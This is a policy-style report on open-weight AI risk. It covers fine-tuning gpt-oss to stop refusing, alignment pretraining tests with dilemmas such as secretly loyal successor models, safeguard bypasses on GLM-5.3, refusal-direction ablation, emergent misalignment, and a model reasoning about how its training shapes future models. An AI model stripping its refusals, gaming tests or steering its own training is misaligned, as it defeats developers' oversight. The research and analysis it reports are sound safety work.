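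A company that hosts its own model can avoid some of this trade-off. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) suggests giving the public a filtered version and trusted users the full one. This doesn't work for an open release, because anyone can pass on the weights. Moonshot did publish a score with and without the cuts. Maier called this rare and suggested asking other developers to do the same.

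### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, Wallace and colleagues, all at OpenAI, tested how dangerous the model could become in expert hands. They trained the larger version, which has about 120 billion parameters, to stop refusing requests and to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. They assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and millions of dollars to spend on computing, but without the means to build such a model from scratch.

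OpenAI researchers compared the retrained gpt-oss with the company's closed model o3 and, in biology, with three open models: DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below "High" capability, the level at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The retrained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's biology tests and did worse on the others. It fell short of human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. On tests by SecureBio, an outside non-profit, it was about level with o3 on average and three to five points ahead of DeepSeek R1.

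The extra training improved the model's hacking very little. Neither gpt-oss nor o3 could complete any of five simulated network attacks without hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the retrained model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve three-quarters of a professional-level set.

They concluded that the release might add slightly to the biological capabilities of open models but would not substantially advance them. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) adds that its internal safety group reviewed the tests and agreed that the model stayed below "High", and OpenAI then released the model.

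A company testing its own release has an interest in the result. OpenAI chose the tests, the threshold and the rival models for comparison, and its own group reviewed the outcome. It had good reason to keep the retrained models private, but this prevents outsiders from repeating the test on them.

Wallace and colleagues did not give the rival open models the same dangerous training as gpt-oss, so they compared gpt-oss at its worst with rivals closer to their ordinary state. That makes gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to the others than it probably was, whereas a study designed to flatter the company would have made it look safer. This apparent flaw therefore supports the study's conclusion.

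The estimate of absolute danger could be too low. The team had little training data for some skills, used simple tools and did not restore the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out. An attacker who did better on any of these might produce a more dangerous model. The comparison with other open models is therefore more trustworthy than the finding that gpt-oss stayed below "High".

Wallace and colleagues also warned that many small advances could add up to a dangerous level of capability. Their finding applies to the models of August 2025. By late 2026, an open-weight model could match Claude Mythos 5 on simulated networks, so comparing a new release with the best existing open model sets a much weaker limit than it did for gpt-oss.

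### Novices in a real laboratory

Most of OpenAI's biology tests were written questions, and a model that answers them well may still be little help with lab work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off. The trial is relevant to open weights too, since it shows roughly how much models of that strength could help novices with fewer safeguards in place.

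The participants worked alone for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Their tasks represented the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

Four people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed all three core tasks, compared with five without it (6.6 per cent), a difference well within chance. The AI group did better at growing cells, with 69 per cent succeeding against 55 per cent, but this fell just short of statistical significance. Participants found the models useful for step-by-step instructions. In the DNA task, the models often gave wrong sequences and materials, and novices could not easily spot the errors. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

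The trial was too small to rule out a real effect, mainly because the tasks proved so hard. Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted that 12 per cent of participants would finish without AI and 27 per cent with it. At the actual success rates, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues added an analysis that pooled all the tasks. It estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean AI lowered the chance, to 2.62. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked.

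So the trial is decent evidence against a very large effect from mid-2025 models and weak evidence against a modest one. It also shows that high scores on written tests can overstate how much a model helps in practice, which makes OpenAI's conclusion about gpt-oss a little more reassuring.

The trial is much weaker evidence about later models. CTC Sentinel (2026), a journal on terrorism published at West Point, argues that capability rises with each generation and that people should assume all leading models will eventually be able to help terrorists unless safeguards stop them. Some of the obstacles in the trial look temporary. Better models make fewer errors such as wrong DNA sequences, and Hong and colleagues note that specialised biology systems had already reduced these errors by the time the study was published. Novices are also getting more practice with AI. Manual skill may improve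 more slowly, because a person still has to keep a cell culture free of contamination, however capable the model is.

Hong and colleagues say their results may not be a suitable estimate of worst-case risk. The participants did not have to buy materials or set up a laboratory, which made their work easier than a real attempt, but they had no expert help. Two funders, the AI industry's Frontier Model Forum and the charity Sentinel Bio, each had one representative on the advisory board but no authority over the design.

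### Training models on stories about AI

Models may learn behavior as well as dangerous facts from public text. The web has many films, novels, forum posts and research papers about AI systems that deceive people or refuse to be switched off. A model trained on this text might learn that AI systems behave that way and then do so itself. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment, where misalignment means that an AI pursues aims its developers did not intend.

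In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran the first controlled test. They compared four models of 6.9 billion parameters. The first was the unfiltered model from *Deep Ignorance*, and the second was trained on data with most text about AI removed. The other two were trained on the full data plus millions of synthetic documents, about 1 per cent of the total, in which AI systems in difficult situations behaved badly (for one model) or well (for the other). The documents imitated news articles, research papers, textbooks and science fiction.

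The team then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 dilemmas, each with two possible actions. In one, the model must design its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or, secretly, to the model's own. The first set of dilemmas came from articles and similar sources, and the synthetic documents covered situations like these. The second set was based on textbooks and had no matching documents, so it is a better test of whether the effect spreads to new situations.

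| Training text | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus stories of misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus stories of well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Good examples had by far the largest effect, and this effect carried over to the new questions. The extra bad examples raised misaligned choices by only six points, and did not raise them at all on the textbook questions. Removing text about AI helped on both sets, which suggests ordinary web text does some harm. But the filter also removed neutral discussion of AI, so the result does not show how much of that harm comes from safety research.

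All four models then went through the same post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model that had seen good examples made misaligned choices 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the one trained on ordinary text. Surprisingly, the model that had seen extra bad examples throughout its initial training also behaved better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that post-training may remove bad behaviour more easily if the model has already learned to recognise it.

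That fits a distinction O'Brien and colleagues drew a few months earlier. They suspected that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from few documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with harmful requests.

Adding good examples also takes little compute. Including them only in the last 1 per cent of the initial training worked nearly as well as including them throughout. After post-training, models given no special instruction made misaligned choices 15.2 per cent of the time, compared with 13.2 per cent when the examples were included throughout. The models lost between two and four percentage points on average across seven tests of general ability. However, in some versions where the team added bad examples only near the end of the initial training, the increase in misaligned choices survived post-training.

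A model that answers two-option questions correctly may still behave badly during a week of unsupervised work. The models tested were small, the team could afford only one training run for each condition, and the post-training left out the reasoning training that leading companies now use. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) describes mixed results from later studies. In one, the benefits survived further training by trial and error. In another, they tended to disappear during reasoning training, and more realistic tests showed no clear improvement. The AI Futures Project has argued that post-training affects a model's alignment much more than initial training does.

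### What follows for publishing safety research

These experiments raise the possibility that publishing a paper about how AI might go wrong does harm by adding to the next AI's training material. Bostrom's analysis of open publication did not include this risk. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* takes it seriously and notes that today's agents come from models exposed to discussions of misalignment.

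On present evidence, any one paper would probably do too little harm to justify withholding it. Stories of misaligned AI did no lasting harm when the team spread them throughout the initial training, but they did in some versions where the team added them late. Even the late versions used about 500 million tokens of such stories, and a single paper is a tiny fraction of that. Keeping a paper private would also deprive its authors of outside criticism.

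Developers are better placed than authors to deal with the problem because they choose the training data. They can add good examples without removing anything, and if one company publishes its examples, every other company can use them. Tice and colleagues released their models and about 11 billion tokens of synthetic text, so other developers can use the good examples and researchers can study the bad ones.

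A model that learns from published papers how a particular test or monitor works might behave well only while it is being tested. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* discusses removing such material from training data, which should work better than filtering for general attitudes because the material is knowledge. An author can publish the paper and ask developers to leave it out of training, but this works only if they comply. It also doesn't stop an agent from finding the paper through a web search, the same weakness O'Brien and colleagues found in their biology filter.

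Where a result could help attackers directly, researchers can hold back the dangerous part and publish the rest. O'Brien and colleagues released the code and models from *Deep Ignorance* but not the documents they had removed. Wallace and colleagues described their dangerous training only in outline. Other researchers could still check the *Deep Ignorance* models themselves, but they had to rely on OpenAI's account of the retrained versions of gpt-oss.

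## The record of open-weight models after release

The best closed models have generally been ahead of open-weight models, but open-weight models have usually reached similar ability within months. That delay is roughly how long people have to prepare before users whom no company can monitor have access to a new capability.

### How far open models trail

On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was about three months behind closed models, according to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). For each open model, Raschka found the first day on which a publicly available closed model had scored as high on an index that combines several tests. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

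How far open models lag depends on when one measures it. When Moonshot released Kimi's weights on 4 November, the gap was 64 days, and it then grew by a day every day because no better open model appeared. If every leading open model launched 64 days behind and its successor followed 60 days later, measuring only at launches would give a gap of 64 days, but the gap would reach 124 days just before each new launch and average 94.

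Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months between January and late May 2026. For each day in that period, it took the best open model and found the last date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. It counted an open model as level if it came out ahead in at least 5 per cent of the samples drawn to represent the uncertainty in the scores. When it required the open model's score to be strictly higher, the gap rose to six months. Kimi K2.6, an open model from April 2026, scored 151.6, just below the 153.5 of a closed model released five months earlier. The uncertainty in each score is several points, so the two may count as level under the looser rule, but not under the stricter one.

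The choice of test matters even more. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and put the gap at four to six months on those with public questions, but eight to ten months on those with private ones. Developers can tune their models to public questions, and Epoch AI suspects that open developers do this more aggressively. The same analysis found that the gap was smallest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025, but by Raschka's count R1 was 130 days behind at launch, nearly twice as far as Llama 3.1 405B had been the year before. Estimates this far apart are weak evidence that the gap is closing or widening in general.

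The evidence of a change is better for hacking. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the model matched closed models from four months earlier on 70 short tasks. On a simulated 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a closed model from nearly seven months earlier. AISI had measured gaps of six to ten months through most of 2025. It treats the long attack as weaker evidence because it has few such tests and because a model may stall due to poor planning rather than a lack of hacking skill.

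The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the same model. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model matched a closed model from February in hacking and one from the previous December in overall ability. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, from Epoch AI, found that the August successor, GLM-5.3, lagged further behind closed models than the shortest estimates for GLM-5.2.

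| Estimate | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General index, on 3 December 2026 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General index, daily average for January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter rule |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8–10 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, overall ability | 6 months |
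| CAISI | GLM-5.2, hacking | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2, short hacking tasks and long attacks | 4 and 7 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3, hacking | 6–7 months |

Open models can stay the same number of months behind closed models while falling further behind in ability. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated that open models lag closed ones by 4.4 months in the length of task they can complete. If that length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models, the best closed model can handle tasks about 1.7 times as long as the best open model can. If it doubled every three months, the same lag would mean tasks 2.8 times as long.

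All these estimates leave out models that companies have built but not released, so they probably understate the lead of closed developers. The omission matters less for defenders, because a hospital or software maintainer cannot use an unreleased model to prepare.

### What the gap gives defenders

Suppose a closed model first shows a dangerous skill in month 0. Open models match it in month g, and defenders need d months to fix the weaknesses it exposes. If d is larger than g, people are vulnerable for d − g months after the open release. Otherwise, defenders finish the fixes by the open release.

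Breaking into a well-run company network is a recent example of such a skill. AISI built a simulated network called Zero Energy with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that those two OpenAI models compromised it without human help in every run they completed. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The conditions were generous, with OpenAI's safeguards off, nobody defending the network, and a setup error that gave the models extra access at the start, but at $168 a run an attacker could afford many failed attempts.

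Month 0 was probably September 2026. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for hacking, a first for an OpenAI model. The rating means that, with the right tools, the model can find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. If AISI's four-to-seven-month lag holds for this skill, an open-weight equivalent would arrive between January and April 2027. The repair times below are invented.

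| What has to change | Repair time, d | Exposure if g = 4 | Exposure if g = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A browser that updates itself | 1 month | None | None |
| A firm's rules on who can log in to what | 6 months | 2 months | None |
| Old hospital equipment that needs replacing | 18 months | 14 months | 11 months |

Much of the argument over whether the gap is four months or seven concerns the middle row, because a browser maker can cope with either gap and a hospital can't cope with either.

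The calculation assumes that defenders start in month 0, but most do not. AISI published its result on 1 December, three months after OpenAI's rating. A firm that started then and needed six months would finish in month 9. With g at 4, it would be exposed for five months instead of two. Telling defenders a month earlier reduces their exposure as much as delaying the open release by a month. Z.ai did a little of both with GLM-5.3 in August, when it held back the weights for two weeks and gave selected security partners access first, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The delay adds about half a month to g, which helps defenders who can patch within two weeks but few others.

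Repair time also includes getting the fix to users, and this delay can itself be dangerous. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) examines the "patch gap" between the day a developer publishes a fix and the day users receive it. Mozilla publishes fixes for its Firefox browser before it ships them. GLM-5.3 used those fixes to identify the flaws and build attacks that compromised six recent Firefox releases. One attack, which cost about $1,000 in computing to build, let a website read files on any visitor's computer. In a case like this, publishing the fix puts users at risk until they receive it. Finding flaws faster does not help if delivery stays slow, so a developer would do better to shorten the time between publishing and shipping.

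The formula also assumes that attackers are harmless until month g, which is too optimistic. Some will trick a closed model into helping them before then, and a state may have a comparable model of its own. The value of g can also change. AISI warned in July that its measurements did not predict whether open models would repeat the sudden jumps in hacking skill that closed models made in April. Kimi K3.1 Pro, even with some hacking material removed from its training, has since matched a June model in AISI's tests, a gap of about five months. The jumps therefore do not appear to have given defenders much extra time.

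### Misuse on record

The best-documented criminal uses of AI in hacking involve closed models. In August 2025 Anthropic described a criminal who used its Claude Code tool to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them. That November it reported that spies had used its product in a campaign against about 30 targets, and it attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) calls it the first large-scale cyber espionage "conducted almost entirely by AI". Booz Allen sells security services, but the facts came from Anthropic. Anthropic banned the accounts it identified and notified affected organisations.

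Less is publicly known about the use of open-weight models in hacking. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, described malware that used one of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models to write commands for searching victims' computers. The malware reached the model through Hugging Face's hosted service, so the requests passed through a company's machines. If the attackers had run the model on their own server, investigators would have had only the traces on the victims' systems.

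The number of known cases is a poor guide to which kind of model does more harm. Anthropic can see what its customers type, but Z.ai cannot see what people do with a downloaded copy of GLM-5.2. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe contrasts the campaigns Anthropic documented with "private inference", in which attackers run a model on their own machines. If, to use invented numbers, investigators detected one in five misuses of closed models but only one in a hundred misuses of open ones, ten known cases involving closed models would represent 50 real ones, while a single known case involving an open model would represent 100.

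The bias is smaller where the harm itself is visible. Fake intimate images are discovered because victims or people they know see them, whatever software made them, and such images remain the clearest record of harm from open models. A theft of company data may never be discovered, or may look like any other theft.

One way around the problem is to look past individual cases and check whether attacks in general rose after a strong open model was released. Nathan Lambert, who defends open models, tried this with GLM-5.3. More than a month after the weights came out, he saw little public evidence that much had changed, and he suggested that even an open-weight Claude Mythos in April would have been "fine". A wave of disclosures of critical flaws in widely used software followed, which some called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), Lambert largely stood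 by his argument but was nervous about it, and he conceded that "fine" was perhaps the wrong word for a period of expensive, forced repairs.

Neither the quiet month nor the noisy one is strong evidence about the effects of open-weight models. Defenders often find the flaws that are disclosed, perhaps with closed models, which were improving over the same weeks. An attack also needs more than a flaw. The Firefox attack, for example, works only if someone visits the attacker's page. Lambert's evidence counts against predictions of immediate collapse, but little can be inferred from it about slower harm or the stronger models that followed.

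There is better evidence that safeguards on open models are easy to bypass. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time, but failed against Anthropic's own safeguarded models. The researchers work at Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer. However, AISI, which has no model to sell, also met hardly any resistance when it tested earlier open models. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused a task, and AISI responded by repeating the request.

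On tasks that both models always solved, AISI paid $12.50 a task for Claude Opus 4.5 and 28 cents for DeepSeek V4-Pro. A criminal who needs only skills that both models have can therefore make about 45 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Claude.

### Safety research that needs the weights

Some safety research is impossible through a paid interface. Interpretability is the clearest example, because researchers have to read a model's internal numbers and often change them. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They compared the models' internal activity on harmful and harmless requests and found a single direction in that activity that controlled refusal. Erasing the direction stopped the models from refusing, and adding it made them refuse even harmless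 requests. The paper shows a benefit of open weights, because the result explains why refusal training is so fragile, but also a risk, because anyone with the weights can use the same method to remove that training with little compute.

Open weights also let outsiders check a surprising result and build on it. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, trained models to write insecure code without telling the user. Some then gave malicious answers on unrelated subjects, including praise for the idea of AI enslaving people. The effect was strongest in OpenAI's closed GPT-4o, but it also appeared in an open Qwen model. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect in open models with as few as half a billion parameters, small enough to study on modest hardware. With GPT-4o alone, outsiders could have repeated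 the training through OpenAI's service but could not have examined the model's internals.

Access to weights helps auditors for similar reasons. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that an auditor who sees only a model's answers will miss faults that someone with the weights could find. With the weights, an auditor can search mathematically for prompts that produce harmful output instead of guessing, or train the model a little further to check whether a dangerous ability that seemed absent was only hidden. AISI says that some of its Model Transparency team's work depends on access to weights.

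Apollo Research's October 2026 study of GLM-5.3 is a less clear case. Apollo reported that the model occasionally reasons, unprompted, about how its actions during training will shape future models. Researchers have to read the model's full written reasoning to notice this, and a company can choose to provide that through a paid interface too. But because the weights are open, Z.ai cannot later hide the reasoning or withdraw the version Apollo tested, so anyone who doubts the finding can check it.

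Most of these benefits require access to a model's weights but not their publication. A company could let chosen auditors examine a closed model's weights on its own premises, and OpenAI evidently let AISI test its models with safeguards off. But a company is unlikely to choose a critic or a student with an odd idea. Researchers can study many questions just as well on a weaker open model, which supports releasing some capable models but not necessarily the most capable one. That argument fails only for problems that first appear in the most capable models.

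### Why companies open and close models

Meta long gave the clearest commercial argument for openness. In 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that Meta did not make its money by selling access to models, so giving them away cost it little, and that it did not want to depend on a rival's platform. A year later he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it released openly. In April 2026 it launched Muse Spark, which Epoch AI lists as available only through an interface. Safety concerns may have contributed to the change, but so may commercial ones, since a company can lose paying customers when they can download the same model for free.

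Alibaba's decision in November 2026 to withhold the weights of Qwen4-Max was closer to its existing practice than to a reversal. Epoch AI's list shows that the previous generation's top model, Qwen3-Max, was also available only through an interface in September 2025, while Alibaba published the weights of smaller models. The free models attract developers, while Alibaba charges for access to its best one. Google does much the same with its open Gemma and closed Gemini models, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

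Z.ai and Moonshot have released the weights of their strongest models, which may help them win foreign customers. A foreign bank, for example, may refuse to send its data to a server in China but be willing to run a Chinese model on its own machines. Amazon can gain from giving a model away because it rents out the computers people use to run it. These motives fit the economic models of openness fairly well, though companies seldom say which motive led to a release.

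The same commercial incentives can lead a company to develop dangerous capabilities. Z.ai deliberately trained GLM-5.3 on hacking tasks in controlled environments, according to Axios. It advertised a score of 84.5 per cent, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5, on a test of finding known flaws, a skill that security teams want. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.ai's two weeks of restricted access with the lasting registration rules that OpenAI and Anthropic apply to their strongest hacking models.

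### Government reviews and the case each way

A US executive order in October 2023 asked for a review of open-weight models. The resulting 2024 report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, from the Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration, advised against restricting open weights at that time. It found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently, and recommended that the government collect evidence and be ready to act on it. This advice was reasonable for the models of 2024, none of which could attack a company network unaided.

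The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio and colleagues makes no policy recommendation but describes the risks more firmly. It says open-weight models have real benefits, especially for people with few resources, but stresses that developers cannot recall or monitor them after release. The report predates Claude Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3. According to Mozilla, Washington debated a ban on open models in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

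Supporters of openness can point to the studies above and to competition. By Mozilla's figures, the best open model in September scored two points below Fable 5 at 30 per cent of its price. Supporters also worry that if only a few companies hold the best tools for finding flaws, everyone else will need those companies' permission to defend themselves. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to roughly 200 organisations, which leaves out nearly every hospital and small software project in the world. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into the site. Hugging Face's chief, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more.

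Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk, told The Next Web that this was overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. His example supports both sides of the argument, since restricted release leaves out defenders like hospitals, but they are also the least able to use an open model before criminals do. Which matters more depends on whether someone else, such as a software supplier or a government, can defend them.

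A third view, published in the law and security outlet Lawfare, is that keeping such models from bad actors is an "unwinnable battle", so governments should focus on hardening systems. The short gaps support the claim that bad actors will eventually get these models. But in the calculation above, hardening lowers d and delay raises g, and a month gained from either is worth the same. If open models will eventually match a skill, the value of a delay depends entirely on what defenders do with the extra time.

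By the marginal-risk test, holding back matters most for the first open model with a new dangerous skill, because releasing it ends the head start for all defenders. A fifth model at the same level adds little risk and may give defenders a cheaper tool. Z.ai was near the frontier in August, so its choice about whether to hold back mattered more than most.

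## Studies that score companies against their pledges

Three groups have graded AI companies on their safety promises, and their results differ. OpenAI got 83 per cent for keeping the promises it made to the White House, 33 per cent for its safety framework, and a C on a scorecard of its overall safety practices. Much of the difference comes from what each group counted as evidence. This can be a company's account of what it has done, its promises about the future or its actual conduct, and a company can do well on one and badly on another.

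### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI signed in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The companies intended to keep the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force.

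The White House commitments were three pages long and included no test for whether a company had kept them. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) created one by turning each of 30 phrases from the text into a yes-or-no question.

| What the companies promised | Questions | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Have insiders and outsiders attack their models to find dangers ("red-teaming") | 3 | 35% |
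| Share information about risks with each other and with governments | 4 | 53% |
| Protect unreleased model weights | 3 | 17% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Mark AI-generated sound and images so that people can recognise them | 4 | 92% |
| Report publicly on what models can do, their limits and their risks | 7 | 64% |
| Study risks to society, and protect privacy and children | 4 | 55% |
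| Apply AI to problems such as cancer and climate change, and educate the public | 3 | 35% |

The researchers used only what each company had published about itself by the end of 2024, and ignored leaks and press reports. A company got no point for an action unless they found a document showing it had taken that action. Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 company-question pairs and agreed on 76 per cent. Two people guessing at random would have agreed on about half, so the questions left a lot of room for judgement. The whole team discussed and settled the other 117 cases.

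One of the 30 questions concerns a promise to empower "trust and safety teams", the staff who deal with abuse of a company's products. A company got the point if it named such a team and its documents showed that the team had adequate resources or the authority to address risks. Adobe described an AI ethics engineering team but gave no clear evidence of the team's power, so it did not get the point. Google and Inflection did, because they had built trust and safety checks into their preparations for model launches and let their teams use a full range of tools against abusers. Anthropic and OpenAI did not get the point because the researchers could not find a document showing that their teams had enough power, though those teams may have had just as much.

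The promise to protect children was even vaguer. Meta got the point for working with two child protection organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting child sexual exploitation there. Wang and colleagues credited any constructive step, even if the company contradicted it elsewhere. They questioned whether commitments this general mean anything.

### How the 16 signatories scored

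OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points, followed by Anthropic with 24, Google with 23 and Microsoft with 22. Apple came last with 4. The average score was 53 per cent, but Wang and colleagues reported 52 per cent in the abstract they published in October 2025.

The average score of 17 per cent for protecting model weights, with 11 companies on zero, attracted the most attention. Both figures count Palantir as zero, but the paper's table of individual scores gives it all three points. Using that score would raise the average to 23 per cent and leave 10 companies on zero, so a different reading of one company's documents can move the industry average by six percentage points.

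Companies also have a better excuse for saying little about security than about any other pledge, since a detailed description of their defences could help a thief. But each of the three points went to at least one company, so the others could probably have disclosed more without much danger. The zeros matter less for the several signatories that hardly develop models, and for Meta, which was giving away the weights of its main models at the time, although it still had to protect them before release.

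Some high scores are equally uninformative. Anthropic got all four points for marking sound and images because it makes no models that produce them. Excluding those questions would lower its score from 80 to 77 per cent. All 16 companies got a point for joining a forum on safety standards because they belonged to the same US government consortium. All 16 also reported what their models could do, which companies have to do anyway to sell them.

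The July 2023 signatories averaged 69 per cent and the September group 45 per cent. The two months between signings can't explain much of the difference, because both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence. Wang and colleagues suggested that the early signatories' business practices already fitted the commitments better. Six of the seven July signatories had joined the industry's Frontier Model Forum by the end of 2024, and they averaged 74 per cent. The seventh, Inflection, scored 37 per cent, below the September group's average. A single company is weak evidence, but it suggests that being a large developer of leading models mattered more than signing early.

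The wording also changed between the two rounds. The July commitments covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, including GPT-4. Under a literal reading, a company that stayed just behind the leaders could have signed and taken on very few obligations. The September version covered any model more powerful than the company's own best. The researchers scored every company on its main model at the end of 2024, a sensible compromise that held some early signatories to more than they had strictly promised.

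The scores don't measure how much the commitments changed companies' behaviour, because a company that already tested its models before July 2023 got the same credit as one that began because of the pledge. Wang and colleagues recommended more precise promises, fitted to what each company does, and public reports on how each company has kept them. A company could publish such a report six months after signing and explain what it did only because of the pledge.

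### Twelve safety frameworks

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI scored the frameworks that 12 companies published after a 2024 summit in Seoul. They assessed what the companies had promised to do, not what they had done. Their 65 criteria come from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance, and are grouped into four equally weighted dimensions.

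| Dimension | What a good framework would contain | Median | Best company | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | Known dangers, a way to look for new ones, and step-by-step accounts of how each could cause harm | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | How much risk the company accepts, and which measurements would show that it has reached the limit | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 39% |
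| Risk treatment | Safeguards for each level of danger, with evidence that they work | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% |
| Risk governance | Who decides, who can object, and who checks | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% |
| Overall | | 18% | Anthropic, 34% | 54% |

The last column is the score of an imaginary company that copied the best answer to every criterion from the other 12.

Each criterion has a scale from 0 per cent, for no mention, to 100 per cent, for an exemplary commitment. "We will" scores higher than "we may consider". One criterion asks whether the company has described the most risk it would accept. Meta got 75 per cent for listing specific outcomes it must prevent, such as widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud. Google DeepMind got 10 per cent because it referred to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining that phrase.

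A harder criterion requires a company to state both the severity and the probability of the harm it would accept, for example less than a 1 per cent chance a year of more than $500 million in damage. OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but did not say what probability of this it would accept. It scored 10 per cent on this criterion, and no company scored higher.

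Anthropic came first overall with 34 per cent, followed by OpenAI with 33. G42, an Emirati company, was third with 24 per cent, and Cohere came last with 8. OpenAI would lead Anthropic by 33 per cent to 29 if governance were given no weight.

The best score was so low partly because companies left whole subjects out. No framework got more than 10 per cent for committing to look for unidentified kinds of risk. None promised to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference. The median company got 6 per cent for its safeguards against loss of control, because most frameworks described research still to be done. Frameworks that did cover a subject often did not commit the company to a decision. No company got more than 50 per cent for its promise to halt development if safeguards proved inadequate.

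### Whether nuclear and aviation standards suit AI

Stelling and colleagues called their criteria an aspirational benchmark and accepted that low scores may be natural in such a young field. An airline can estimate the risk of engine failure from millions of flights, but no one has comparable records of AI systems helping to build weapons. A company that set a 1 per cent limit on that risk would have no reliable way to tell whether it was within it. An invented number could be worse than admitting ignorance, because people might trust it.

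The same lack of experience is also an argument for strict standards. Aviation became safer largely by studying crashes. If an AI accident could be irreversible or worldwide, the industry may not get many chances to learn that way, so it needs to set limits and safeguards beforehand. Companies also find it harder to lower a standard once they have written it down.

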